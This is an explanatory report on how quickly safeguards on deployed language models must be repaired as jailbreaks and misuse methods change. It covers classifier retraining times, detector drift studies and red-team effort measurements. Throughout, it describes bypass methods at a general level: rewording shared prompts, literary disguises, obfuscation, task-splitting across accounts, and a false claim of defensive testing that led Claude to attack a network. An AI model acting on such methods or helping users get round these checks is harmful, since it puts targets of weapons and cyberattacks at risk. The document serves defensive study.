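# How Quickly Safeguards on Deployed AI Systems Must Be Updated as Jailbreaks and Misuse Methods Change

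## What are safeguards on a deployed AI system, and what does keeping pace mean?

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the company that built it can use, either in a chat application or through a connection to their own software. Its safeguards are the measures the developer uses to try to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The systems discussed here are large language models, which are programs that answer written requests. Much of the public documentation comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both concentrate on a few severe harms, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. A model that can help a vaccine researcher or a network administrator has much of the knowledge an attacker wants. Because a developer cannot remove that knowledge without making the model less useful to legitimate users, it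 tries to control what the model does with the knowledge instead.

Attackers typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a technical paper on one kind of safeguard. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. If that is right, a safeguard needs repair for as long as the model is in use, and the speed of repair matters as well as the strength of the original defence.

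### Jailbreaks and other misuse methods

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific request, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic focused its defences against biological weapons on universal jailbreaks because, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), most of the danger lies in long, difficult processes that would require an attacker to query the model repeatedly.

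Suppose a restaurant puts a chat assistant on its website and instructs it never to reveal the recipe for the house sauce. The assistant declines when asked directly, but a customer happens on an odd phrasing that gets it to recite the recipe. That is a jailbreak. It is narrow if the phrasing works only for the sauce, and universal if it also gets the assistant to reveal the bread recipe, the suppliers' prices and the manager's telephone number. A second customer works out the recipe without any odd phrasing. Over a week, she asks which peppers keep best, how long a sauce of that colour usually simmers and when to add the vinegar, and combines answers that were each acceptable on their own.

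The second customer has a misuse method that is not a jailbreak. A *misuse method* is any way of obtaining harmful help from a model. Jailbreaks are one kind, and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts is another. A third is stealing the login credentials of a customer whom the developer has exempted from its filters, which Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists as a threat. The difference affects how developers repair safeguards, because without a jailbreak there may be no faulty prompt to block. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that filters built by prompting a language model tend to miss a harmful request once the user breaks it into innocuous steps or spreads it over several accounts. The word "bypass" covers misuse methods with or without a jailbreak.

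### The layers, and how fast each can change

Developers stack several safeguards, so that a request that slips past one may still meet another.

Refusal training comes first because it is part of the model itself. After the model has learned from large amounts of text, the developer trains it further on examples of requests to decline and rewards answers that people or other models judge acceptable. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, on difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the trained model on its own answered safely 87.9% of the time, leaving the rest to the other layers. To change what a model has learned, the developer has to retrain it, retest it and release a new version. OpenAI lists retraining as a separate need that its repair team may identify, but gives no timeframe for it.

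One large gain in refusals came with a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also found a way to partly avoid the delay of retraining. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained Astra in advance so that it can make the model refuse more for users flagged as potentially high risk, presumably by changing a setting, without new training.

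The second layer consists of classifiers, smaller models that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. ChatGPT Agent applies two in sequence to all traffic. A fast one picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. Because a classifier is separate from the main model, the developer can change it without changing the main model. The quickest change is to adjust the threshold, the score at which the classifier blocks. Probes, very simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, are also relatively quick to retrain, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, though developers generally have to retrain them for every new version of the main model. Custom classifiers built on a full language model take longer to develop.

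In May 2025, Anthropic published times for retraining a classifier of that larger sort. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Computing is therefore a small part of the delay. The company's response plan allows 1 to 10 days for most adjustments, and weeks to months when an attack exposes a fundamental weakness and calls for a new kind of defence. In a companion document from the same month, Anthropic aimed for "days to weeks", depending on the threat. These are the developer's own figures, and the shortest come from an experiment on stored attack data, so they are better evidence of how long retraining takes than of how long a real incident lasts.

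Offline monitors review conversations after they have taken place. Unlike live filters, they do not have to decide within moments and at low cost, and Anthropic finds that this makes their judgments better. They cannot intervene during a conversation, and their main use is to reveal what the live layers missed. Neither company gives a time for changing such a monitor. It should be one of the easier safeguards to change, since it never delays an answer and a new version can review whatever old logs remain under privacy and retention rules. The pace drops where employees read the flagged conversations themselves, which the Frontier Model Forum calls inherently slow and difficult to scale.

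Monitoring can lead to an account ban. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it determines that a user committed a bannable offence, and it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Establishing the offence takes longer than the ban itself because it often requires human review. Before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI rehearsed the process on two days of its own testers' traffic. Every active tester entered the queue for human review, and staff banned the accounts. But banning a user doesn't fix the bypass, so anyone else who knows the technique can still use it.

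Finally, access rules determine who may use which version of a model. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier blocks, and OpenAI at first opened Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. Tightening such a rule is an administrative step. For example, Anthropic reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on for an exempted customer if it identifies potential misuse. Loosening a rule takes longer because staff vet each applicant by hand.

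### The life of one bypass

The following timeline traces a single bypass that a developer repairs with a new classifier. The dates are invented.

| Event | Day | Exposure window | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a working bypass | 0 | opens | |
| The finder, and perhaps others, use it | 0–20 | running | |
| The developer learns of it | 20 | running | starts |
| The developer trains and tests a new classifier | 20–21 | running | running |
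| The repair goes live | 23 | closes | ends |
| The developer checks the repair against new variants | from 23 | still open if the repair fails | resumes if the repair fails |

The *exposure window* is the time from when an attacker first has a working bypass until a fix is live. The *time to fix* is the part of that window after the developer learns of the bypass. Here the exposure window is 23 days and the time to fix is three days.

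The window opens at discovery because the attacker can obtain harmful answers from that moment, whether or not anyone at the company knows. The developer can at best work out the date afterwards from logs. Halving the time to fix in the example would shorten the window by a day and a half, while noticing the bypass a week sooner would shorten it by seven days. Yet the repair times that developers publish cover only the period after they notice a bypass. For the earlier period, Anthropic judges it unlikely that a malicious user would find a highly effective universal jailbreak well before paid testers and people who post jailbreaks in public also find it. That may be right, but attackers who succeed have every reason to keep quiet, and we can't learn anything about them from how quickly a developer retrains.

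The last row of the table is easy to neglect. A repair that stops the reported prompt may miss a reworded one that works in the same way, which leaves the window open. OpenAI's repair team may therefore confirm before patching that it can reproduce the jailbreak and that the automated systems missed it, and then update the safety tests afterwards. For Astra, OpenAI also reruns the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that the old repairs still hold. Some jailbreaks cannot be repaired quickly. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic allows a higher rating for one that exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch.

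### Why a hasty repair blocks harmless requests

A classifier can make a mistake by blocking a harmless request (a *false positive*) or by letting a harmful one through (a *false negative*). Someone who fools a classifier with a jailbreak is causing a false negative on purpose. If the developer lowers the threshold for blocking, the classifier catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

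In OpenAI's test of the second-stage monitor in ChatGPT Agent, which used a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 83.8% of the content it was supposed to catch, but about 35 of every 100 passages it flagged did not belong to the restricted categories. OpenAI chose this trade-off knowing that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses. Ordinary traffic contains few such hard cases, but even a low refusal rate can be a problem. An earlier classifier system from Anthropic refused 0.38% of production traffic and raised computing costs by 23%, and according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, both made the system less practical to deploy.

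Speed makes the problem worse because, just after a report, the developer has examples of the attack and not much else. A classifier trained on them learns whatever they have in common, including subject matter such as the vocabulary of microbiology, which students and doctors also use. To separate the attack from the subject, the developer needs harmless examples that look like the attack, which someone has to write or collect. In Anthropic's own quick retraining experiment, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed the rise to heavier blocking of general biology and believed that more harmless training examples could probably mitigate it. In June 2026, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users of the newly released Claude Fable 5 "may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers".

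Training a classifier to allow harmless queries takes longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which let it release the model before finishing a more precise filter. It introduced a narrower classifier in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the work involved. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on dangerous material. Fallbacks on biology questions, in which a less capable model answers instead, fell by about 85% in testing. The comparison with the half-hour retraining is inexact, since one change tightened a filter and the other loosened it, but it suggests that the extra time goes into separating harmless queries from dangerous ones.

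Counts of false positives also need careful interpretation, because they depend on what the developer forbids. Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, and part of the improvement came from a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities. A developer may also block some requests it believes are harmless, as a buffer that Anthropic calls a safety margin.

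### What keeping pace requires

How quickly developers must fix bypasses depends on how often new ones appear, how long each keeps working, and what someone can do with one in that time. Multiplying the first two gives the share of time that a bypass is available, provided they do not overlap. If a new universal jailbreak appeared every 30 days and each worked for three days, one would be available 10% of the time. If one appeared every week, that would rise to more than 40%, even though the developer fixed each one just as quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks of its protected models to be available on no more than one day in every 5 to 10. This forecast left out jailbreaks that their finders keep secret.

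How much an attacker can do within the window depends heavily on the type of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both assume that a novice trying to build a biological weapon would need the model's help over weeks or months, and Anthropic mentions dozens of queries. A single three-day window would not get such a project far unless another opened soon after. Anthropic concedes that this assumption could be wrong, because someone might quickly get a workable plan from the model and then carry it out alone. When a single answer is enough to cause the harm, an attacker needs only an afternoon, so cutting the window from ten days to three only reduces the number of people who can exploit it. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot fix copies that people already have, so the window stays open for those copies.

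A developer keeps pace if the periods when an attack works stay too short and too scattered for someone to cause the harm in question, and if repeated fixes don't add so many false positives that honest users give up on the model.

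## How quickly do attack methods change, and how soon does a fixed detector go stale?

A detector is a classifier trained to recognise attacks from the examples its developer had at the time. If attackers later change their methods, the inputs resemble those examples less, and the unchanged detector misses more attacks. Engineers call this change in inputs *distribution shift*. How fast a jailbreak detector goes stale depends on what the attackers change. The most detailed measurements date from 2023, when people traded jailbreaks on open forums.

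### How long shared prompts circulated

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups were small, averaging two accounts and 42 days of sharing. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Five prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

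These figures show how long people kept posting a prompt and its variants, not how long it worked. To measure that, Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts against three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the 11 main groups obtained a harmful answer 68.5% of the time from the March 2023 version, 67.1% from the June version and 10.3% from the November version. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves, because the November model refused the failed prompts even when they attached a simple sum. This defence was much weaker against the same technique in altered wording, and changing one word in ten raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7%.

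Newer data on shared jailbreaks do not update these lifetimes. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Attacks transferred poorly from one model to another, but the study did not follow each attack until it failed. The paper also repeats a claim from earlier literature that new variants often appear within days of a patch. That is plausible given how little rewording was needed in 2023, but the study did not measure it.

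Jailbreaks can change in wording without becoming more sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed more than two million conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary requests. In the one large dataset with usable dates, the complexity of users' messages stayed stable, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers attribute the drop in toxicity to model updates and dispute the idea of an escalating arms race. Their evidence is strongest for casual users and offensive content, because they counted a jailbreak as successful only when software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, so a polite request for help with a weapon could be missed.

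### New techniques, new combinations and old techniques on new models

A bypass that surprises a developer may use a new technique, combine old techniques in a new way, or use an old technique that works again because the model has changed, and each case needs a different repair. If the technique is new, the developer has to obtain examples of it for the detector. Rapid response, which updates safeguards from a few observed examples, is meant for this situation. If the bypass is a new combination, a detector may already recognise parts of it. If an old technique works again, a detector that reads incoming requests may need no change, because the text resembles earlier attacks and the weakness is in the model's own refusals.

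The Indian Express reported in 2026 that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting harmful requests into literary form, which may be a new technique. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, said that nearly any change of style could work similarly. If so, a detector trained only on literary requests would miss requests disguised in many other styles, and the developer would need to train it to recognize disguised requests in general.

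Old techniques and new combinations of them can work on a model within a day of its release. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of adversarial testing, and at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. NeuralTrust combined a jailbreak it already had with storytelling, and Tenable used a method similar to a known technique. Both said they had obtained instructions for an improvised incendiary weapon within three or four messages. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and reported that simple obfuscation still worked.

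These claims come mostly from security vendors, who benefit from publicizing them, and the weapon is crude compared with the harms that developers guard against most heavily. The timing is still believable because the attacks required little invention. A bypass within a day of release is evidence that existing methods work on a new model, but only weak evidence about how quickly people think of new methods.

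A model can also become more vulnerable to a technique that its predecessor resisted. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attackers to try 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. A single attempt with a published method that rephrases requests persuasively succeeded on 0.42% of requests against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The attacking model differed between the two rounds, so Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size. The tests also excluded production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring. Another attack became less effective after the same update, with its success rate on child-safety requests falling from 10.2% to 5.5%.

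*JailMeter* (2026), however, retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success generally fell on newer models, especially within a family. Franco likewise found that fixed disguises, such as encodings and ciphers, succeeded in fewer than 0.2% of attempts on the two models he tested. Some old techniques do stay blocked, but a developer can't assume that any particular one will.

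Part of the reason may be chance during training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models with a billion parameters each. They started from 75 models, three trained on each of 25 collections of text. The three differed only in a random seed, which set the model's initial values and the order of the text. They then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order.

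Two copies from the same initial training run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for copies from different runs on the same text. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in safety training, and in 27% of pairs from different initial runs. The prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on a model from a separate run. If large commercial models behave the same way, which the experiment could not test, a developer should expect the ranking of old jailbreaks to change whenever it trains a new model from scratch. The timing of these changes would depend on the developer's release schedule, not on what attackers do.

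### How a detector trained once decays

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how a detector's performance changes over time. They built a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. They call these real user interactions. That fits the harmless requests, which come from logged chatbot conversations, but the jailbreaks are a mixture of collected prompts and simulated use.

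About 3,000 of them come from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site, found 76 distinct jailbreaks that suited their purpose, and drew ten for each day of the period. Half the time they favoured jailbreaks with many votes, to imitate novices who use well-known ones. The other half of the time they favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest. Each jailbreak appears about 40 times on average. The researchers attached a different harmful request to each copy so that the detector could not memorise the requests.

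The other 900 or so came from Shen and colleagues' forum collection, whose labels were not accurate enough for training a detector. After removing duplicates, Piet and colleagues had 2,674 prompts. They used keyword filters to discard 1,036 single-purpose role-plays, and searched for typical phrases to find likely universal jailbreaks, which they checked by hand. They labelled the remaining 1,320 prompts by hand. For the harmless set, they ran each logged request through a small language model, inspected about 1,200 that produced a flagged reply, and found 54 hidden jailbreaks.

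They trained a three-billion-parameter language model as a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. With the threshold set to block one harmless request in a thousand, it missed 2 of every thousand jailbreaks at first and 55 of every thousand nine months later. Its detection rate was still high, at 94.5%, but its miss rate had risen more than 27-fold.

An average miss rate can also hide a jailbreak that always works. Suppose a detector always catches 19 of 20 popular jailbreaks but never the other one. If people use all 20 equally, it misses 5% of attempts, but an attacker who knows which one it misses always gets through. Piet and colleagues report an average over their sample, so the 5.5% could mean that every attacker has a small chance of getting through or that a few prompts work reliably. A developer would need the miss rate for each technique to know which is true.

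### Retraining a detector on its own labels

The obvious remedy is to have people label new prompts every week and retrain the detector, but labelling everything would be prohibitively expensive. Piet and colleagues tried *self-training*, in which the detector supplies the labels itself:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. During the next week, the detector labels each new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
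3. At the end of the week, the developer adds those prompts to the training set and treats the detector's labels as correct.
4. The developer retrains the detector on everything collected so far and uses the new version for the following week.

A detector retrained on its own labels can keep up with changing jailbreaks only while each new set overlaps enough with the one before. Suppose jailbreaks contain phrase A in March, both A and B in April, and only B in May. A detector trained in March and never updated would miss the May prompts. A self-trained detector would flag the April prompts because they contain A, learn from them that B also indicates a jailbreak, and so catch the May prompts. If attackers skipped the April stage, it would label the May prompts harmless, and retraining on those labels would teach it that B was safe.

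In the 2023 data, the changes did overlap. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed under different schedules. A dash means the researchers gave no figure.

| Labelled by people at the start | Test period | False positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels, weekly | Own labels, monthly | Human labels, weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Whole period | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | – | 0.3% |
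| One month | Last month | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | – |
| One week | Whole period | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

The quality of the labels mattered more than the frequency of the updates. When the detector started with a month of good labels, self-training did as well as human labelling, and by the last month there was no difference between weekly and monthly updates. With only a week of labels to start, the schedule mattered much more. Weekly self-training removed less than half of the misses, and monthly self-training removed almost none. Even then, updating every two months with human labels kept misses at 0.4%.

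Cheaper ways of retraining did not work as well. Retraining only on the half of the data about which the detector was least certain raised misses from 0.2% to 2.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly worse than the 2.0% from never retraining. The detector's own labels are most likely to be wrong on prompts it is uncertain about, and without the easier examples nothing offsets those mistakes. A cheaper version of the detector, in which only the last part of the model was trainable, also got worse when retrained on its own labels. A developer who automates updates would need to check every new version against trusted labels before using it.

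The results support regular retraining, but they don't show that a week is the right interval. Developers could instead update when the attacks change. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors the mix of incoming attacks and signals when it has shifted enough to warrant recalibration or adding a new source of attacks. The detector does not judge whether any single prompt is a successful jailbreak, so a developer would run it alongside the blocking filter.

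### Looking for unfamiliar attacks by their results

Piet and colleagues built a second system, *active monitoring*, to detect techniques that don't resemble earlier ones by looking at what a prompt makes a model do. It first selects conversations in which a moderation tool flags the model's reply as harmful. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. The system replaces that request with ten other harmful requests, one at a time, each for a different type of harm, and sends each resulting prompt to a small test model. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, the system classifies the wording as a universal jailbreak.

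Ten harmful replies of the same type count as one because, with a long prompt, the test model sometimes ignores the replacement and answers the original request again.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, so it was considerably worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks. But it did better on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the training data. It caught 51% of the successful prompts of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring's accuracy also held steady over the ten months, since it does not depend on the wording of past attacks.

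The monitor starts from a harmful reply, so it can find an attack only after the attack has succeeded. It can shorten the period of exposure but not prevent it. It also tends to miss narrow jailbreaks, which fail when the request inside them changes. Its false positive rate of 1% is ten times the stricter rate used in the retraining tests. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the main detector's training set.

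### What the slow drift leaves out

The prompts in this collection may change more slowly than the prompts that work for attackers. A jailbreak on a voting site keeps its votes after it stops working unless people return to change them, so the simulated novices go on choosing it. By November 2023, most of the popular prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had failed against the newest GPT-3.5. Many of the simulated users kept choosing prompts like these when someone determined to get an answer would have switched to others.

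The benchmark also misses private attacks. The Indian Express reports that some people keep their jailbreaks to themselves, and the forum study found that one group of Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly. Those prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The benchmark cannot record this delay because Piet and colleagues dated each JailbreakChat prompt from the day its votes peaked. A detector trained on a jailbreak only once it becomes popular may therefore miss months of earlier private use.

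The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. Regular retraining may do little against an *adaptive attack*, which is designed or adjusted to beat the specific defence it faces. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware detectors over three years and found that keeping up with ordinary change and resisting deliberate evasion were largely separate problems. In one setting, training on evasive examples held the attackers' success rate to 0.6%, but adding the usual updates for drift raised it to 19.4%. A method designed for both purposes kept it at 0.6%. Malware and jailbreaks differ in many ways, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to jailbreaks. But a developer who retrains every week on ordinary traffic should also test each new version against people trying to beat it.

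### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Retraining helps when an attack leaves a recognisable pattern in the prompt, but some misuse leaves very little. The Indian Express reported that researchers at the security firm LayerX found Claude would attack a computer network if they told it, in a few plain sentences, that they were testing the network's defences. This is a borderline jailbreak, since the lie is part of the prompt, yet an honest security tester would write much the same words. LayerX had reported the loophole to Anthropic weeks earlier, and it was still open. Closing it might also have prevented companies from using Claude to test their own networks.

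Here the attackers did not need to change their method. They replace a jailbreak when a patch breaks it, but a false claim of defensive work may keep working because blocking it would also hurt legitimate customers. Retraining the detector on more prompts would not solve this problem, because it would not reveal who was telling the truth. The developer needs other evidence, such as proof of identity or a record of what the user does next.

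Monitoring has sometimes supplied that evidence. Anthropic tracked activity on its systems and discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate about 30 companies and government agencies. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it had disrupted state-sponsored groups trying to use its tools for deception and malware, according to SC Media. Experts who spoke to The Indian Express doubted that companies could rely on monitoring, given the volume of activity and their reluctance to ban legitimate users.

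Retraining would help even less against people who split a task into several requests or spread it across several accounts. The detectors trained on the 2023 data judge each prompt separately, and Piet and colleagues excluded attacks that take several turns. To catch such misuse, the developer has to connect requests over time and between accounts, so how long it keeps records and how well it can link users matter more than when it last retrained the detector.

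How quickly these methods change is much less certain than how quickly public jailbreaks change. The reported cases are isolated incidents, and calculating a rate would require regular observations. In the LayerX case, the same simple claim kept working for weeks after the developer knew about it, so a method can last a long time without the attacker changing it.

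## How much work does it take to get past the newest safeguards?

Attackers find fewer bypasses when each one takes more work, which gives the developer longer to make each repair. Suppose attackers together put in 100 hours of skilled work a month trying to break a model. If a bypass takes 100 hours to find, about one appears each month, and if each repair takes three days, a bypass is available 10% of the time, as in the earlier example. If a bypass takes only 10 hours to find, about ten appear each month, and the developer has to make each repair in about seven hours to stay at 10%.

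This calculation assumes that every bypass takes as much work as the one before. But an attacker can often adjust a blocked bypass instead of starting again, and the tests on reworded forum prompts suggest that small changes may be enough. Most published figures give the work needed to break a system once. The pace of updates depends more on the work needed to break it again after a repair, which few tests measure.

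### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to get past them. Its testers pose as attackers and search for a universal jailbreak that makes the model comply with a high share of the harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse. They have found one in every system they have tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

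Some systems now take much longer to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes by finding and applying a public jailbreak. For the newer one, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The two attacks worked about equally well, so AISI describes the change as a roughly fortyfold rise in effort. It expects a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack.

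The fortyfold figure compares looking up a known attack with inventing a new one. It suggests that public jailbreaks no longer worked on the newer system, but it is weaker evidence that inventing a jailbreak had become forty times harder. The figure also comes from a single pair of systems, which AISI does not name. In a shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, since the answers could be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

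AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of safeguards and to the companies' work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. The seven hours may therefore be partly due to fast fixes, in which case the time would fall if the developer stopped updating the safeguards.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) gave some of the times his team at AISI had needed to jailbreak models. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours and one for other harmful requests about 10 minutes. Davies called time a rough metric, and these are single cases. Still, a thirtyfold gap within one model means that its developer can't choose one repair time for every harm. A three-day repair might be adequate for biological misuse but nearly useless for a harm where finding the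 next bypass takes 10 minutes.

Safeguards are harder to get past for the types of misuse where developers have spent more on defenses. Developers have built special classifiers for biological weapons, and AISI adds that misuse with few harmless applications may be easier to block without hurting legitimate users. Making models more intelligent has helped much less. In a public attack competition run by AISI and the company Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can read messages that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

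### Cyber safeguards in 2026

AISI's more recent tests concern attacks on computer systems. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final version because OpenAI had given it a misconfigured copy.

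GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI tested the model over several rounds and reported the jailbreaks it found, and OpenAI improved the system in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

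These rounds come closest to measuring how much work it takes to break a system again after a repair. OpenAI doesn't say how long each round took, so the effort may have risen gradually. But if each repair had delayed the testers by weeks, they probably couldn't have kept finding universal jailbreaks within hours. For these testers, at least, blocking the reported jailbreaks caused little delay.

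Ordinary attackers would be slower because they lack the access AISI had. AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy it applies, and the classifiers' decisions as they came in. Someone without that access has to guess why an attempt failed. How much longer an equally skilled outsider would need is unknown, so the hours are best read as a minimum for people of AISI's ability.

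They also don't mean that safeguards have become weaker since the seven-hour result, because that test was about biology. In OpenAI's own evaluation on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 also did better on biology than on cyber, catching 94.8% of the biological material it was supposed to catch and 80.6% of the cyber material.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost an attacker

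The most detailed figures on effort come from Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) introduced the design. The "constitution" is a written set of rules that describe which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Anthropic used it to generate artificial examples of both and trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's answer as it was generated. When a new threat emerges, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data, so the design suits frequent updates.

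Anthropic put this system through thousands of hours of *red-teaming*, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that further tests had found two kinds of attack that got past the system. Both exploited the fact that each classifier saw only part of the exchange.

Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards, though more examples of the attacks might have helped too. It replaced the request classifier with one that reads the answer together with the request, which caught more attacks but took 50% more compute. To reduce compute, it then added a lighter classifier in front. This first classifier passes anything suspicious to the second and refuses nothing itself, so it can tolerate many false alarms. In the final version, a probe does the first check. It reuses calculations that the main model has already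 made, so it adds almost no compute, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to block. The average works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version by finding one strategy that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted if it met at least half as many of its points as an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic called a bypass high-risk if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

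| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that answered all eight | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
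| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The testers who broke the oldest version on all eight questions reported an average of 27 hours' work. The only tester who did this against the whole-exchange classifier needed 100 hours. For the final version, the only high-risk bypass took 30 hours to find, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. The total is the better guide to how often bypasses will appear, because it includes the hours of testers who found nothing. If attackers put in 100 hours a month, as in the example above, they would find a bypass like this about once every 17 months.

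But that estimate depends on a single event. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk bypasses on average. If each query is treated as an independent attempt, testers would have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. At the two intermediate versions' rates, the expected number is below two, so the tests can't establish that the final version is harder to break than those versions.

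The skill of the testers matters too. No one in the bounty programme broke the third version on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version's clean record also comes from bounty testers, so a developer can use it to estimate roughly how often a crowd of motivated people will succeed, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a specialist team will.

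The reductions in computation and refusals are clearer than the gain in robustness. The final version adds less than a twenty-eighth as much computation as the oldest version. In a month-long trial, it refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the January 2025 system. Most of that drop came before the redesign, since the oldest version in these tests already refused only 0.073%. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the final version's false positive rate should be below 0.05%.

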